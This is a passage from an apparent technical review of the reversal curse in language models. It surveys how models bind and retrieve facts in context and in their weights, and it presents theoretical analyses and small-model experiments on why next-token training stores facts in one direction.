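Gur-Arieh and colleagues measured these contributions by fitting a simple formula to Gemma's answer probabilities on one task. The formula scores each statement by adding a bell curve centred on the positional guess, a bonus for the lexical match and a bonus for the reflexive one. Its predictions had an average similarity of 0.95 to Gemma's answer probabilities, where 1 means identical distributions. A version that used only the exact positional guess reached 0.44, worse than treating all the statements as equally likely (0.50). For questions about the first item, removing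 the reflexive term lowered the similarity from 0.95 to 0.69, while removing the lexical term lowered it only to 0.94. For questions about the last item, removing the lexical term lowered it from 0.94 to 0.75, while removing the reflexive term lowered it only to 0.92.

They attribute the difference to the causal mask. Information about "pie" can't move back to "Ann", so no vector at "Ann" can match a lexical search for pie. They propose that the model instead forms a pointer to "Ann" at the name's own position and copies it forward to "pie". The "pie" in the question then retrieves the pointer, and the final position uses it to retrieve the name.

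The researchers tested whether the vector contained the answer "pie" itself instead of a pointer to it. They changed the second prompt so that its answer was "cod", a word that isn't in the first prompt. Copying the vector didn't make the model say "cod", but copying it one layer later, after retrieval, did. So the earlier vector held something that works only if the word is present in the context.

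Blocking attention supported the extra step. For questions about the first item, blocking the question's word from attending to its match in the statement and to the token after it in layers 8–12 cut accuracy to 6%. For questions about the last item, blocking the question's word from attending to every listed item left accuracy at 90%. In questions about the last item, "Ann" is enough for a lexical search, but in questions about the first item, "pie" first has to collect a pointer from the statement.

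Models can therefore answer both forward and reverse queries about a fact in the context, but the claim that attention can read the fact from either end oversimplifies how they do it. The two kinds of query are asymmetric even in context, and the model can work around this because the later item is still present as a token with its own vector.

### Indexing by entity and relation

Ordinary text contains several facts about each person, so a single number per statement isn't enough. In *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026) studied short passages such as one in which Sean hails from Phoenix and lives in Perm, while Jose was born in Austin and lives in Berlin. They looked for directions in a middle layer of Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B that would predict two numbers for each city, one for the person it belonged to and one for the relation.

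Two to five directions were enough for a near-perfect prediction. The cities formed a rough grid when plotted along the best two, with people along one axis and relations along the other. To test whether the model uses the grid, the researchers asked questions of the form "given like Sean to Perm, Jose to?" and moved the vector at "Berlin" within this plane. The model's score for "Berlin" was highest when the vector lay in the cell for the second person and second relation, and fell as the vector moved away. Shifting the relation number in the question by one also raised the score of the answer in the next column. Moving vectors a similar distance in random directions had little effect.

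The grid adds the relation to Feng and Steinhardt's labels, so the subject and relation of a fact in context give the address of its attribute. But all of these questions ran forward, from the person to the city. The passages were also synthetic, and Dai and colleagues say they didn't examine how the model assigns the numbers or what happens when a subject later becomes an attribute.

*The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026) likewise finds that models look up facts by order of mention, using an order number that counts facts rather than tokens and works for any names. The effect is clearest in Qwen models. In Gemma, the order number explains only 29% of the variation that depends on the question. For paragraphs and facts with two subjects, changing the order number moved Llama's answers only 12–14% of the time. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*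 (2026) found separate sets of directions for order and for word identity in the vectors that attention heads compare, which fits the mixture that Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe.

*One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) concludes that a model rereads a binding from its source when a question needs it, so these addresses aren't a compact record that the model builds once and then consults. The paper gave models two entities with different colours and tried to read each entity's colours from that entity's vector. The right colours were only slightly easier to read than the other entity's, and this advantage disappeared within about 16 sentences of filler.

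### Memory heads and in-context heads

If stored and prompted facts take different routes through a model, some components should matter more for one than for the other. In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) put the two sources in conflict by pairing 248 countries with wrong capitals to make 62,992 prompts. For example, one prompt states that the capital of Poland is London and then asks for the capital of Poland. Pythia-1.4b gave the capital from the prompt 26% of the time and the memorised one 43%.

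For each of the model's 384 attention heads, they then computed how much its output favoured "Warsaw" over "London". Some heads (memory heads) consistently favoured the memorised answer, and others (in-context heads) favoured the prompted one. They chose the memory head with the strongest effect and multiplied its output by −0.7. The model then switched to the prompted answer on 86% of the tuning prompts it had previously answered from memory. Across the full set, prompted answers rose from 26% to 86.2% and memorised ones fell to 4%.

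Pushing the model towards memory was harder. Strengthening the memory head raised memorised answers only from 43% to 50%. The head's weights mostly promoted geographical words, and the same scaling failed on CounterFact, the set of false facts that Meng and colleagues used, where it produced more invalid answers. The head therefore seems to retrieve stored facts about places rather than facts in general, and turning it down removes the main competitor to "London".

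Later papers confirmed that such heads exist but differ on how fixed their roles are. *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) found memory heads and context heads in the later layers. Removing context heads raised the use of memory by 44.0%, and removing memory heads raised the use of context by 38.5%. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) compared tasks that require stored knowledge with tasks that require reading the prompt, and found that all but one of its models relied on different heads for the two. However, *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) reports that one component can contribute to the use of both memory and context.

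Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, point out that heads also switched roles in earlier research after a slight change in the degree of conflict. They repeated the capitals experiment on 31 models without scaling any heads. Larger models tended to favour memorised answers, as Yu and colleagues had found, but rewording the question alone changed the rate of memorised answers by up to 95 percentage points. In Pythia-2.8b, inserting a paragraph about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised the share of prompted answers from 29% to 93%, while in other model families unrelated text often had the opposite effect. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that a fixed head decides between memory and context.

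The evidence supports partly separate components for recalling stored facts and reading facts from the prompt, but not two separate systems. It also comes from cases where the prompt contradicts a stored fact, which show which answer wins but less about how the model produced each one. Geva and colleagues found that attention heads at the end of the prompt extract a stored attribute from the subject's position, and retrieving a fact from the prompt also ends with a head reading an earlier position. The last step may therefore be similar in both cases, except that the head reads an attribute that earlier layers added from the weights in one case and a word from the prompt in the other.

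### Where reading from the context fails

Models can lose track of facts in the prompt when there are too many. *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) gave models a list of names paired with tasks, added distracting text, and asked for one name's task. It measured the number of pairs at which accuracy fell below the midpoint between chance and the model's accuracy on a single pair. Across 29 open models with up to 12 billion parameters, this number ranged from 3 to 24, the largest the test allowed. The median was 3 for models built with training recipes from before 2023 and 16 for newer ones.

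The length of the context matters separately from the number of facts. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues added 10,000 tokens of filler between statements, the positional signal almost vanished for the first half of the list, apart from the first statement. They suggest this could explain why models often overlook material in the middle of long documents. More capable models can go far beyond these limits, as Lampinen and colleagues' Gemini model did with thousands of sentences in its prompt.

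Models do worse on multiple-choice questions when the options come before the passage than when they come after it, and *Lost in the Prompt Order* (2026) examined why. With the options first, the model computes their vectors without any information from the passage, and later tokens can read those vectors but can't update them. The model then has to compare the options with the evidence at the very end. The performance gap between the two orders grew with longer passages. The same restriction on updating earlier vectors keeps "pie" out of the vector at "Ann", but the workaround is less effective here.

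### Architecture and pretraining

A model's architecture influences which mechanism it uses to find earlier tokens. In *Shifting Mechanisms*, Enouen and Galhotra (2026) applied Gur-Arieh and colleagues' method to 22 models. In 13 of them, every attention layer uses rotary position encoding, which gives attention heads the distance between two tokens. The other nine vary position encoding across layers. The ratio of positional to lexical and reflexive retrieval was at least 0.59 in each of the 13 models and at most 0.53 in each of the other nine.

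Those models differ in many other ways, so Enouen and Galhotra also compared small models that another group had pretrained with the same settings apart from attention and position encoding. When the layers that see the whole text had no position encoding, the ratio fell from 0.30 to 0.14. A simple classifier could identify an item's place in the list from its vector 82.7% of the time, down from 94.8%, but it could still identify the object paired with the item 99.4% of the time. Removing position encoding from these layers helped the model find several relevant passages at once but made it worse at choosing between similar keys. With four keys that shared two of their four words, accuracy was 57.4%, compared with 84.6% for the model with position encoding in every layer.

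Architecture alone doesn't produce the skill, however. Pythia-70M has the same basic design as the larger Pythia models, but in Ravulapalli and Chadha's test it recalled a single pair only 7% of the time, against 4% by chance. Size isn't enough either. The five Pythia models from 410 million to 12 billion parameters all fell below the midpoint at 3 to 6 pairs, while Qwen2.5-3B reached the limit of 24. Ravulapalli and Chadha link the difference to the pretraining recipe, but their comparison doesn't show which part of the recipe matters. Among models of up to 3 billion parameters, they found no clear effect of recipe after accounting for size, but that sample included only three newer models.

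Studies of training support the same conclusion. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024) found that the heads that copy information from long prompts are already present in base models, before any training as an assistant. *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* followed ten checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B from 5 billion training tokens onwards, and found that the model began to rely on order of mention when processing questions before it could answer them reliably. Ravulapalli and Chadha also trained small transformers from scratch on the binding task. Success varied greatly with the random starting weights, and in the runs that succeeded, doubling the number of pairs multiplied the training steps needed by about four to six.

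So a model has to learn to use the access that attention provides, and how well it learns depends on its size, training and design details. But training can't remove the causal mask's restriction. The model's vector at "Ann" will still contain nothing about "pie", and the model will still need an order label or a pointer to answer the reverse question.

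## Mathematical analyses of why training stores one direction

When a fact is in the prompt, a model can answer a reverse query by following a pointer from the later item back to the earlier one. A fact learned in training exists only as changes to the weights, so the model has no tokens to follow. Several groups have derived those changes mathematically in models simple enough to analyse exactly.

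### Two facts in one matrix

Take two facts: Daphne Barrington directed "A Journey Through Time", and Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer. Give each of the four items its own vector:

a₁ = (1, 0, 0, 0) for Daphne Barrington

a₂ = (0, 1, 0, 0) for Tom Cruise

b₁ = (0, 0, 1, 0) for "A Journey Through Time"

b₂ = (0, 0, 0, 1) for Mary Lee Pfeiffer

These vectors are orthonormal: each has length one, and the dot product of any two different ones is zero. We can store both facts in one matrix, W = b₁a₁ᵀ + b₂a₂ᵀ, by multiplying each b by its matching a, written as a row, and adding the results. Each column of the table shows what W returns for one input.

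| | Input a₁ | Input a₂ | Input b₁ | Input b₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output a₁ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Output a₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Output b₁ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Output b₂ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Multiplying W by Barrington's vector gives the title, but multiplying it by the title's vector gives nothing:

Wa₁ = b₁(a₁ᵀa₁) + b₂(a₂ᵀa₁) = b₁

Wb₁ = b₁(a₁ᵀb₁) + b₂(a₂ᵀb₁) = 0

Wᵀb₁ = a₁(b₁ᵀb₁) + a₂(b₂ᵀb₁) = a₁

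The third line uses the transpose Wᵀ, which is W with its rows and columns swapped, and recovers Barrington from the title, so the information is in the matrix. But a transformer's forward pass, the computation that produces the next token, multiplies by W and never by Wᵀ. To answer the reverse query, the model would need another term, a₁b₁ᵀ, in this matrix or in another layer.

*Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (2026) traces this kind of matrix to Kohonen's work in 1972. Kosko's bidirectional associative memory of 1988 uses such a matrix for recall in one direction and its transpose for recall in the other, so the one-way limit comes from how a transformer uses the matrix.

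The example doesn't show that training would produce such a matrix, although *Birth of a Transformer* (2023) proves that gradient descent can learn weighted sums of this form when the token vectors are nearly orthogonal. The example also uses vectors that don't overlap, while real ones do. If the product of a₁ and a₂ were 0.1 instead of zero, Wa₁ would be b₁ + 0.1b₂, so a question about Barrington would also retrieve a little of the vector for Tom Cruise's mother. *MLPs are Hebbians* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that this interference matters more inside a transformer, because attention passes on imperfect versions of the input. An MLP layer that returned every fact correctly on its own still gave wrong answers inside a transformer until the right output scored clearly higher than the others.

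The example is also linear, while MLP layers are not. Garcia and colleagues proved that one can nevertheless rewrite an MLP layer as a sum over stored examples:

MLP(z) = (1/F) [y₁K(x₁, z) + y₂K(x₂, z) + … + y_F K(x_F, z)]

Here x₁ to x_F are stored inputs, y₁ to y_F are the layer's outputs for them, and K measures how similar the new input z is to each stored one. The proof requires the stored inputs to be varied enough. The non-linearity changes what counts as similar, but the layer still maps inputs to outputs, as in the key–value lookup.

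Finally, the example doesn't represent a relation and has only one layer. A deeper network could store the reverse link elsewhere, so the example shows only that storing a fact in one direction doesn't automatically store it in the other.

### One joint probability, two ways to compute it

Probability theory leads to a similar conclusion without any assumption about the network. The probability that A and B occur together can be split in two ways:

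p(A, B) = p(A) p(B | A) = p(B) p(A | B)

The joint probability p(A, B) equals both p(A) p(B | A) and p(B) p(A | B), but next-token training on texts that put A first fits only p(A) and p(B | A). *The Factorization Curse* (Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues, 2024) treats the reversal curse as one case of a broader failure. By its definition, a model has the factorization curse if predicting the tokens in some order other than the training order gives a different joint probability.

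Suppose the training text contains 100 equally common name–title pairs, and a model has learned them perfectly. It gives each name a probability of 1/100 at the start of a sentence and the right title a probability of 1 after each name. Together, these probabilities imply that the right name has a probability of 1 given its title. But the training loss has no term for that prediction, so the loss would be the same if the model gave equal probability to each of 50,000 tokens whenever a title came first.

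The model could work out the reverse answer from what it has learned, using Bayes' rule:

p(A | B) = p(A) p(B | A) / [sum of p(A′) p(B | A′) over all candidates A′]

This requires running the forward lookup for every candidate name, and nothing in next-token training requires a model to do that in a single forward pass. Chaudhry and colleagues observed Gemini doing a crude version of this calculation in its written reasoning, where it searched by guessing and checking.

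Kitouni and colleagues' argument also explains why some obvious remedies fail. A text of *n* tokens has *n*! possible orders, and reversing it token by token adds only one more. A model trained on reversed text would learn to produce "Barrington" before "Daphne", but the reverse query needs the whole name in its normal order. In their toy retrieval task, adding token-reversed text left backward accuracy at 0%, whereas reversing the order of entities while keeping each one intact solved the task. Hiding a fixed share of the tokens has a related weakness, because part of a long name will usually stay visible and reveal the rest.

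Some statements can't safely be reversed. "Alice likes Bob" doesn't imply that Bob likes Alice, and a loss that rewarded both orders of "John is tall" would also teach the model "tall is John".

The argument applies to any next-token model of any size. It shows that perfect training doesn't guarantee correct reverse answers, but not that training will produce wrong ones. A network whose weights tied the two directions together could fit the forward text and also answer correctly in reverse. Finding out whether gradient descent leads to such a network requires following the weights during training.

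### Which weights grow during training

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, did this for two simple models. The simpler one reads a single token and predicts the next. Each token has a fixed random vector, and the score for y following x is

score(y | x) = xᵀΘy

where Θ is the only thing the model learns. The training data contained both orders of every pair except one, which appeared only forward. The model therefore had many examples showing that pairs work both ways.

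They proved that the loss on the missing reverse hardly moves:

L_rev(t) / L_rev(0) ≥ (L(t) / L(0))^ε

L(t) is the training loss at time t, L_rev(t) is the loss on the reverse direction missing from training, and ε can be arbitrarily small if the token vectors are long enough. With ε = 0.01, for example, the training loss could fall to a thousandth of its starting value while the reverse loss fell by no more than 7%. The result also covers a model that starts from pretrained weights, provided its predictions for the new pairs are close to uniform.

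The reason is easiest to see when the token vectors each have a single 1, as in the matrix example. Then the score for token j after token i is the entry of Θ in row i and column j, and the score for i after j is the entry in row j and column i. Training on "i, j" raises the first entry and doesn't change the second.

Zhu and colleagues' other model is a one-layer transformer trained on three-token sentences, each made up of an entity, a relation and another entity. Again, some pairs of entities appeared in both orders and others in only one. After enough training steps, the probability of the right answer approached 1 for every sentence in the training data. For the reversed sentences missing from that data, it never rose above 1/M, where M is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, so the model did no better than guessing at random.

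The proof depends on how the loss changes the table of token-to-token weights. Each training sentence updates only the row of the entity that the model reads. An entity that always comes last is predicted but never read, so its row, which a reverse query needs, stays at zero.

These results depend heavily on their assumptions. The weights start at exactly zero, and every entry in the table is a separate adjustable number. The model attends only to the entity and ignores the relation token after it, so each entity can have just one answer. In the simpler model, the token vectors must have so many dimensions that they are almost orthogonal. Under these conditions the two-way pairs can't teach the model a general rule of reversal, because nothing it learns about one pair carries over to another. The theorems show that training doesn't create a reverse link by itself, but they don't rule out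 that it could in a network where facts share structure.

Zhu and colleagues therefore trained deeper networks from scratch on the same kind of data. Their standard model had 24 layers with 12 attention heads each, and learned 140 pairs in both orders and 60 in only one. The probability of the right answer rose to nearly 1 for the training sentences and stayed flat or fell for the reversed sentences left out of training. Scores from the first entity to the second became large, while scores in the untrained direction stayed near zero. The result was the same with 12 or 48 layers, names of up to three tokens, vocabularies of 20 to 2,000 tokens and different ways of encoding position.

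These checks make it unlikely that the effect depends on having one layer. But the networks saw only a few hundred short sequences of arbitrary symbols, so the results are weak evidence about a model trained on much of the internet. The researchers also report a preliminary test in which each sequence contained a fact followed by its reverse, so the forward fact was in context. The same type of network could complete reverses that it had not seen in training. This fits the context–weights gap, although the missing name was always the first token of the sequence, so the model could have succeeded by copying from that position.

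The same method applies to combining two facts. Zhu and colleagues prove, under further assumptions, that if a one-layer transformer learns A→B and B→C from separate sentences, the probability of C given A stays at or below 1/M. Raising the weights from A to B and from B to C does not raise the weight from A to C. Writing out B first solves the problem, because the model then performs two lookups it has learned. A one-layer model has no later layer in which to do the second lookup, so this theorem is a worse guide to large models than the reversal theorem. Zhu and colleagues' 24-layer networks also failed on two-step questions when the entities were unrelated symbols, but succeeded when the three entities in each chain shared a token.

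### The identity bridge

Two years later, another group that included Zhu found a way to make the reverse link appear without showing the model any reversed facts. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang et al., 2026) studies a one-layer transformer whose weight matrix is a product of two matrices, W = W_O W_Vᵀ, as in real attention heads. The two factors tie the entries of W together, which changes the solution gradient descent reaches. Among the matrices that fit the training data, it tends towards one with a small nuclear norm, a measure of size that favours matrices built from few terms.

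Like the table for the two facts above, W has a column for each input and a row for each output. The forward facts need weights in the lower-left block, where names are inputs and attributes are outputs. The reverse facts need weights in the upper-right block. Ma and colleagues proved that when the training data contain only forward facts, the upper-right entries that should link each attribute to its own name are zero. On a reverse query, the model then gives the correct name the same score as every other name.

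The bridge consists of statements that link an entity to itself, such as "The name of Alice is Alice". They contain no information about who is married to whom. Ma and colleagues proved that when the training data includes these statements, the correct reverse answer gets a higher score than every other entity.

A simplified case with one pair shows why. Let f be the weight from a to a, l the weight from a to b (the forward fact), g the weight from b to a (the reverse fact), and m the weight from b to b. The nuclear norm of this two-by-two matrix is

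√(f² + g² + l² + m² + 2|fm − gl|)

Forward facts require only l to be 1, while the bridge also requires f and m to be 1. The table compares the nuclear norm with and without a reverse weight.

| Training data | Norm if g = 0 | Norm if g = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Forward facts only | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Forward facts and bridge | 2.24 | 2.00 |

Without the bridge, adding a reverse weight makes the matrix larger, so training does not favor one. With the bridge, the matrix is smaller when it has all four weights. It then equals (a + b)(a + b)ᵀ, a single term that responds to either entity and returns both, and the relation determines which of the two is output. The representation in this simplified case is close to direction-agnostic.

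The proof for the full model relies on the idealised assumptions that attention always divides equally between the entity and the relation, that entity vectors are orthogonal to one another, and that the vector for "wife" is exactly the negative of the vector for "husband". Ma and colleagues justify the last assumption by pointing to word vectors, in which relations often correspond to consistent directions, and argue that pretraining teaches models something similar. But this assumption gives the model the inverse relation in advance, so the theorem doesn't explain how a model could learn that one relation reverses another. The theorem also describes the direction the weights approach with unlimited training, not their values after a fixed number of steps.

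The theorem is consistent with Zhu and colleagues', since both predict failure when only the forward order appears in the data, but they differ on whether the bridge can help. In the earlier one-layer transformer, every row of weights is independent, so training on "Bob is Bob" would raise the weight from Bob to Bob but not the weight from Bob to Alice. The bridge works only if the weights share factors.

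Ma and colleagues then tested the bridge on a pretrained model, Llama-3.2-1B, with 100 pairs of names matched at random. Fine-tuning on forward facts alone left reverse accuracy at zero, and the direct form of the bridge, "The name of Alice is Alice", didn't help. Reverse accuracy rose to about 50%, for both married couples and parent-child pairs, when they used a reworded version, "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice", together with "The name of Bob is Bob" and six copies of each forward fact.

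Several things limited this success. The model also learned a shortcut, copying the name in the question, so it would answer that Bob's wife is Bob. Accuracy was close to 100% when the names were one-token numbers, about 50% for ordinary two-token names and only 10% for three-token names. Accuracy also depended on the strength of weight decay, a setting that shrinks weights during training. It was 12% at one end of the tested range and 55% at the best setting.

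The reworded bridge adds no logical information, but it may still be useful training data. If the model internally resolves "Alice's husband" to Bob, then "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" trains it to get from Bob to Alice. The model also has to predict Alice's name, which Coda-Forno and colleagues found to be necessary for reversal. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a next-token model can learn a reverse link without reading the reversed sentence, but weaker evidence that the model made the forward link itself two-way.

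### Why masked diffusion models do better

Masked diffusion models learn to predict a randomly hidden share of tokens from the text on both sides. Given "Power is Knowledge", training may hide "Power", so the model learns to predict it from "Knowledge".

That seems to explain why these models handle reversals better, but *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* identifies a missing step. The blank came before "Knowledge" in training but comes after it in the reverse query "Knowledge is ___", and the training objective doesn't require what the model learns for one position to work in the other.

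The paper fills this gap for a one-layer model by splitting the contribution of "Knowledge" to the score of "Power" into two factors:

contribution = α × Y

Y is a stored weight from "Knowledge" to "Power", and α is the share of attention that the blank gives to "Knowledge". Many modern models use rotary position encoding, which affects how much attention one token gives another but not the content that attention copies. Moving the blank therefore changes α but not Y.

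Training on "Power is Knowledge" with the first word hidden raises the weight from "Knowledge" to "Power" and lowers the weights from "Knowledge" to every other word. Each training step therefore also reduces the loss on the reverse query, at least if the step is small. In a left-to-right model, training on the same sentence doesn't change any weight leading out of "Knowledge", so in the simplest case the reverse probability stays at chance however long training continues.

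The reverse query can only use Y if the blank attends to "Knowledge" from its new position. The paper proves that attention scores in the two positions are positively correlated on average, but this requires an assumption about the statistics of the model's vectors that it describes as an idealisation. The experiments on small models give better support. The researchers trained one-layer models on ten-token sequences in one order and changed only the position encoding:

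- With position information added to the token vectors themselves, so that Y is no longer the same everywhere, reverse accuracy was 11.5%.
- With rotary encoding, it was 43.1%.
- With ALiBi, which adds only a fixed distance term to the attention score, it was 99.8%.

Forward accuracy was above 98% in all three cases, and a comparable left-to-right model scored 0% on reverse queries.

The researchers also fine-tuned two large masked diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, and three left-to-right models on facts stated in one direction. The table shows accuracy on facts from the T-REx dataset, and on reverse queries about real parents and children after training from parent to child.

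| Model | Type | T-REx, forward | T-REx, reverse | Parent–child, reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA 8B | Masked diffusion | 92.3% | 81.5% | 48.3% |
| Dream 7B | Masked diffusion | 83.0% | 35.0% | 50.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Left-to-right | 87.3% | 2.8% | 15.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Left-to-right | 89.8% | 2.3% | 0.5% |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | Left-to-right | 100.0% | 0.0% | 3.0% |

Since these are real facts, the models may have learned some of the reverse answers earlier. But earlier learning can't explain why the probability of the right parent rose in both diffusion models while they trained only on the forward order. Attention scores in the two positions were also positively correlated, as the one-layer theory predicts. The proofs don't extend to these models, which have many layers and fill in blanks over several steps.

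The paper distinguishes this effect from reading a fact in the prompt. In a reverse query, the prompt contains "Knowledge" but not the statement linking it to "Power", so attention can find the word, but the link has to come from Y. If the prompt contained the original statement, the model could answer from that, and a correct answer would not be evidence about storage. The paper applies the same reasoning to chains of thought, which help a model use facts it has already retrieved but don't guarantee that it can retrieve them in reverse.

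The link in Y runs only from "Knowledge" to "Power". A separate weight links "Power" to "Knowledge", and the model learns it when training hides the last word instead. Masked diffusion models do better because one sentence trains both links, and position encoding lets the model use them in either word order. Their better scores are therefore consistent with the one-way account, as is Guo and colleagues' finding that a two-way edit to such a model takes two entries.

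### Networks in which facts share structure

Nearly all these proofs treat entities as unrelated symbols, so that a fact about one pair has no bearing on another. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) questions this assumption and describes an alternative to pairwise association, a geometric memory in which the vectors of entities come to reflect how they are related overall. In small networks of linked items, this geometry emerged even when the training data contained no reverse links, although larger path-finding tasks still needed reverse links. The paper suggests that theories of the reversal curse may need to be reexamined, but it doesn't show that models with such a geometry can answer the reverse queries studied here.

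Kim and colleagues provide a more direct challenge, because some of their models overcame the reversal curse after training on a body of relational knowledge. They fitted a matrix to the relation "husband" in these models' internal vectors, and its transpose predicted "wife" far better than chance. This is a learned version of Wᵀb₁ = a₁. In models that still had the reversal curse, no such matrix worked consistently across the eight relations they tested.

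The researchers calculated the transpose themselves, so the result doesn't show which part of the network does the equivalent when it answers a reverse query. But it shows that training can produce a network in which one matrix fits both directions of a relation, which can't happen in Zhu and colleagues' models. The difference probably comes from the data. Family relations constrain one another (a child's mother is usually the father's wife), so a network that represents them consistently can predict facts it hasn't seen. Isolated pairs, such as Daphne Barrington and her film, lack these constraints, so connecting the two directions brings no similar benefit.

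## Training small models to test how facts are stored

Two groups, Zhu and colleagues and Kim and colleagues, trained networks from random weights on invented facts, so they knew exactly which sentences were in the training data. Nobody knows this for a large pretrained model. Zhu and colleagues' networks never answered reverse queries left out of training, but some of Kim and colleagues' networks did. Several other groups have used the same control to test whether transformers must store facts as one-way lookups or only tend to.

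### One embedding for each entity

Wang and Sun first gave every entity and relation a single learned embedding, so "Tom Smith" was one symbol instead of two words. The data had six pairs of opposite relations (such as "wife" and "husband") and two separate sets of entities, a practice group and a test group. The model was trained on every fact about the practice group in both directions, so it could learn which relations were opposites. For the test group, it was trained on each fact in only one direction, chosen at random, and then had to answer the query in the other direction.

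The models were ordinary left-to-right transformers, and Wang and Sun scored them by mean reciprocal rank. For each question, the model ranks every entity as a possible answer and scores 1 divided by the rank of the right one, so 1 for first place and 1/2 for second. Mean reciprocal rank is the average of these scores over all questions. Random guessing among thousands of entities would give an average close to zero. The table gives the results by model depth and practice group size.

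| Layers | 2,500 entities | 10,000 entities | 50,000 entities | 100,000 entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.823 | 0.861 | 0.947 | 0.964 |
| 6 | 0.890 | 0.858 | 0.951 | 0.861 |
| 12 | 0.810 | 0.878 | 0.951 | 0.960 |
| 18 | 0.823 | 0.850 | 0.944 | 0.975 |

A question scores at most 1/2 when the model ranks a wrong entity first, so even the lowest score, 0.810, means the model ranked the right entity first for at least 62% of the questions. The scores are slightly inflated, because Wang and Sun trained for three million steps and reported the checkpoint that scored best on the test questions. But the training data contained none of the reversed facts in the test, so the models can't have memorised the answers. Left-to-right training therefore doesn't necessarily cause the reversal curse in a transformer.

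The one-layer scores seem to conflict with Zhu and colleagues' proof that a one-layer transformer cannot do this. The results probably differ because Zhu and colleagues gave every pair of tokens its own weight, though neither paper makes the comparison. Learned embeddings pass through weights that all the facts share, so a regularity in the practice facts can carry over to other facts.

### Why names bring the failure back

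Real names usually have several tokens, so Wang and Sun next gave each entity a two-token name, like a first name and a surname. Each token belonged to ten entities, and no two entities had the same pair. The practice group had 50,000 entities. At that size, models had scored about 0.95 when the entities had no names. With names, reverse accuracy was 0.0% at every depth, whether or not the model used the same embeddings for input and output.

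Wang and Sun suggest two causes. One is that the model represents an entity inconsistently when reading its name and when producing it. When a model reads "Tom Smith", its lower layers combine the two tokens into one vector for the person, at the position of "Smith". When Tom Smith is the answer, the upper layers have to build a vector that leads to "Tom" and then "Smith". Next-token training doesn't force these two vectors to be alike. If they differ, "Tom Smith's wife is Mary Stone" and "Mary Stone's husband is Tom Smith" have no vector in common, and the practice facts can't teach the model that one reverses the other. Grosse and colleagues made a similar point about lower and upper layers. Wang and Sun's single-embedding models avoid the problem because the loss compares each prediction with the entities' own embeddings.

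The other proposed cause is entanglement, in which learning about one entity disturbs the vector for another. Suppose that the last MLP layer involved in recognising names produces the vectors a and b for two people:

a = α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + …

b = β₁v₁ + β₂v₂ + …

Here v₁, v₂ and so on are the columns of the layer's output matrix, while α and β are its activations for the two names. Training on a changes the columns, and b uses the same ones. If L is the loss and η is the size of a training step, one step that involves both people changes a by

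Δa = −η‖α‖² ∂L/∂a − η(α·β) ∂L/∂b

The term with ∂L/∂a is the change that would lower the loss on a. The term with ∂L/∂b is a correction meant for b, and its size depends on how much the two activation patterns overlap. If both patterns have length 1 and α·β = 0.5, every correction to b also changes a by half as much, in the same direction. Two people with the same surname probably activate many of the same units. The derivation covers one layer and leaves out the residual connection, but Wang and Sun expect the disturbance to build up with depth.

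To test the inconsistency idea, they built a model that uses the same vector for an entity whether it is the subject or the answer. The design follows the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), in which a network predicts the internal representation of what comes next instead of the raw input. A recognition part turns each name into one vector, and further layers use the subject and relation vectors to predict a vector for the answer. Training moves the prediction closer to the vector that the recognition part produces for the right entity than to the vectors of other entities in the same batch.

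This model could answer reverse queries, scoring 0.864 on average over three runs with one layer in each part. The score fell to 0.533 with three layers in each part, and to 0.230 with three recognition layers followed by eighteen others. It also fell as more entities shared a token, and in some deeper models it was nearly zero once twenty did. Both trends are what one would expect from entanglement.

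Widening the layers from 768 to 1,280 units helped only a little, but replacing the last recognition layer with a memory layer helped much more. A memory layer has very many hidden units, only a few of which respond to any one name, so it comes close to giving each name its own embedding again. Extra capacity doesn't explain the gain, since the two wide transformer layers it replaced had almost as many parameters (61.1 million against 61.4 million). An ordinary next-token model with memory layers still failed, so removing entanglement is not enough while the inconsistency remains.

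The repair relies on knowledge that Wang and Sun built in by hand, including where in the sequence each entity's vector forms. The memory layer also assumes that each name stands for a different entity, which would fail for a person with two names. The repaired model outputs a vector instead of a name, and the researchers check which entity's vector is nearest. The experiments identify conditions under which a small transformer can learn reversal, but they are weaker evidence that inconsistency and entanglement cause the failures in GPT-4 or Gemini.

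Ma and colleagues provide some support with a proof that their reversal task with the identity bridge is equivalent to another kind of inference, in which the model learns that two subjects share one property and infers that they share another. In their example, the two subjects are "Alice's husband" and "Bob". Both have the name Bob, and the wife of Alice's husband is Alice, so Bob's wife should be Alice too. The training data therefore has to link a person identified through a relation to the same person identified by name. This is close to Wang and Sun's consistency problem, although the connection is an inference from the two papers.

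Models can sometimes infer reversed relations even when names span several tokens. Kim and colleagues trained ordinary next-token models on 1,000 invented families of ten people, with names such as "Emily Scott Wall". For half the families, the text gave all 36 relations between the members. For the other half, it named each person's sons and daughters but not their father or mother, and the test asked for those parents. They trained 27 models, three at each of nine strengths of weight decay, and all of them learned the training text perfectly. The models with weight decay below 1.0 consistently failed the test. At stronger settings, some reached near-perfect accuracy and others still failed, so the outcome depended partly on the random starting weights.

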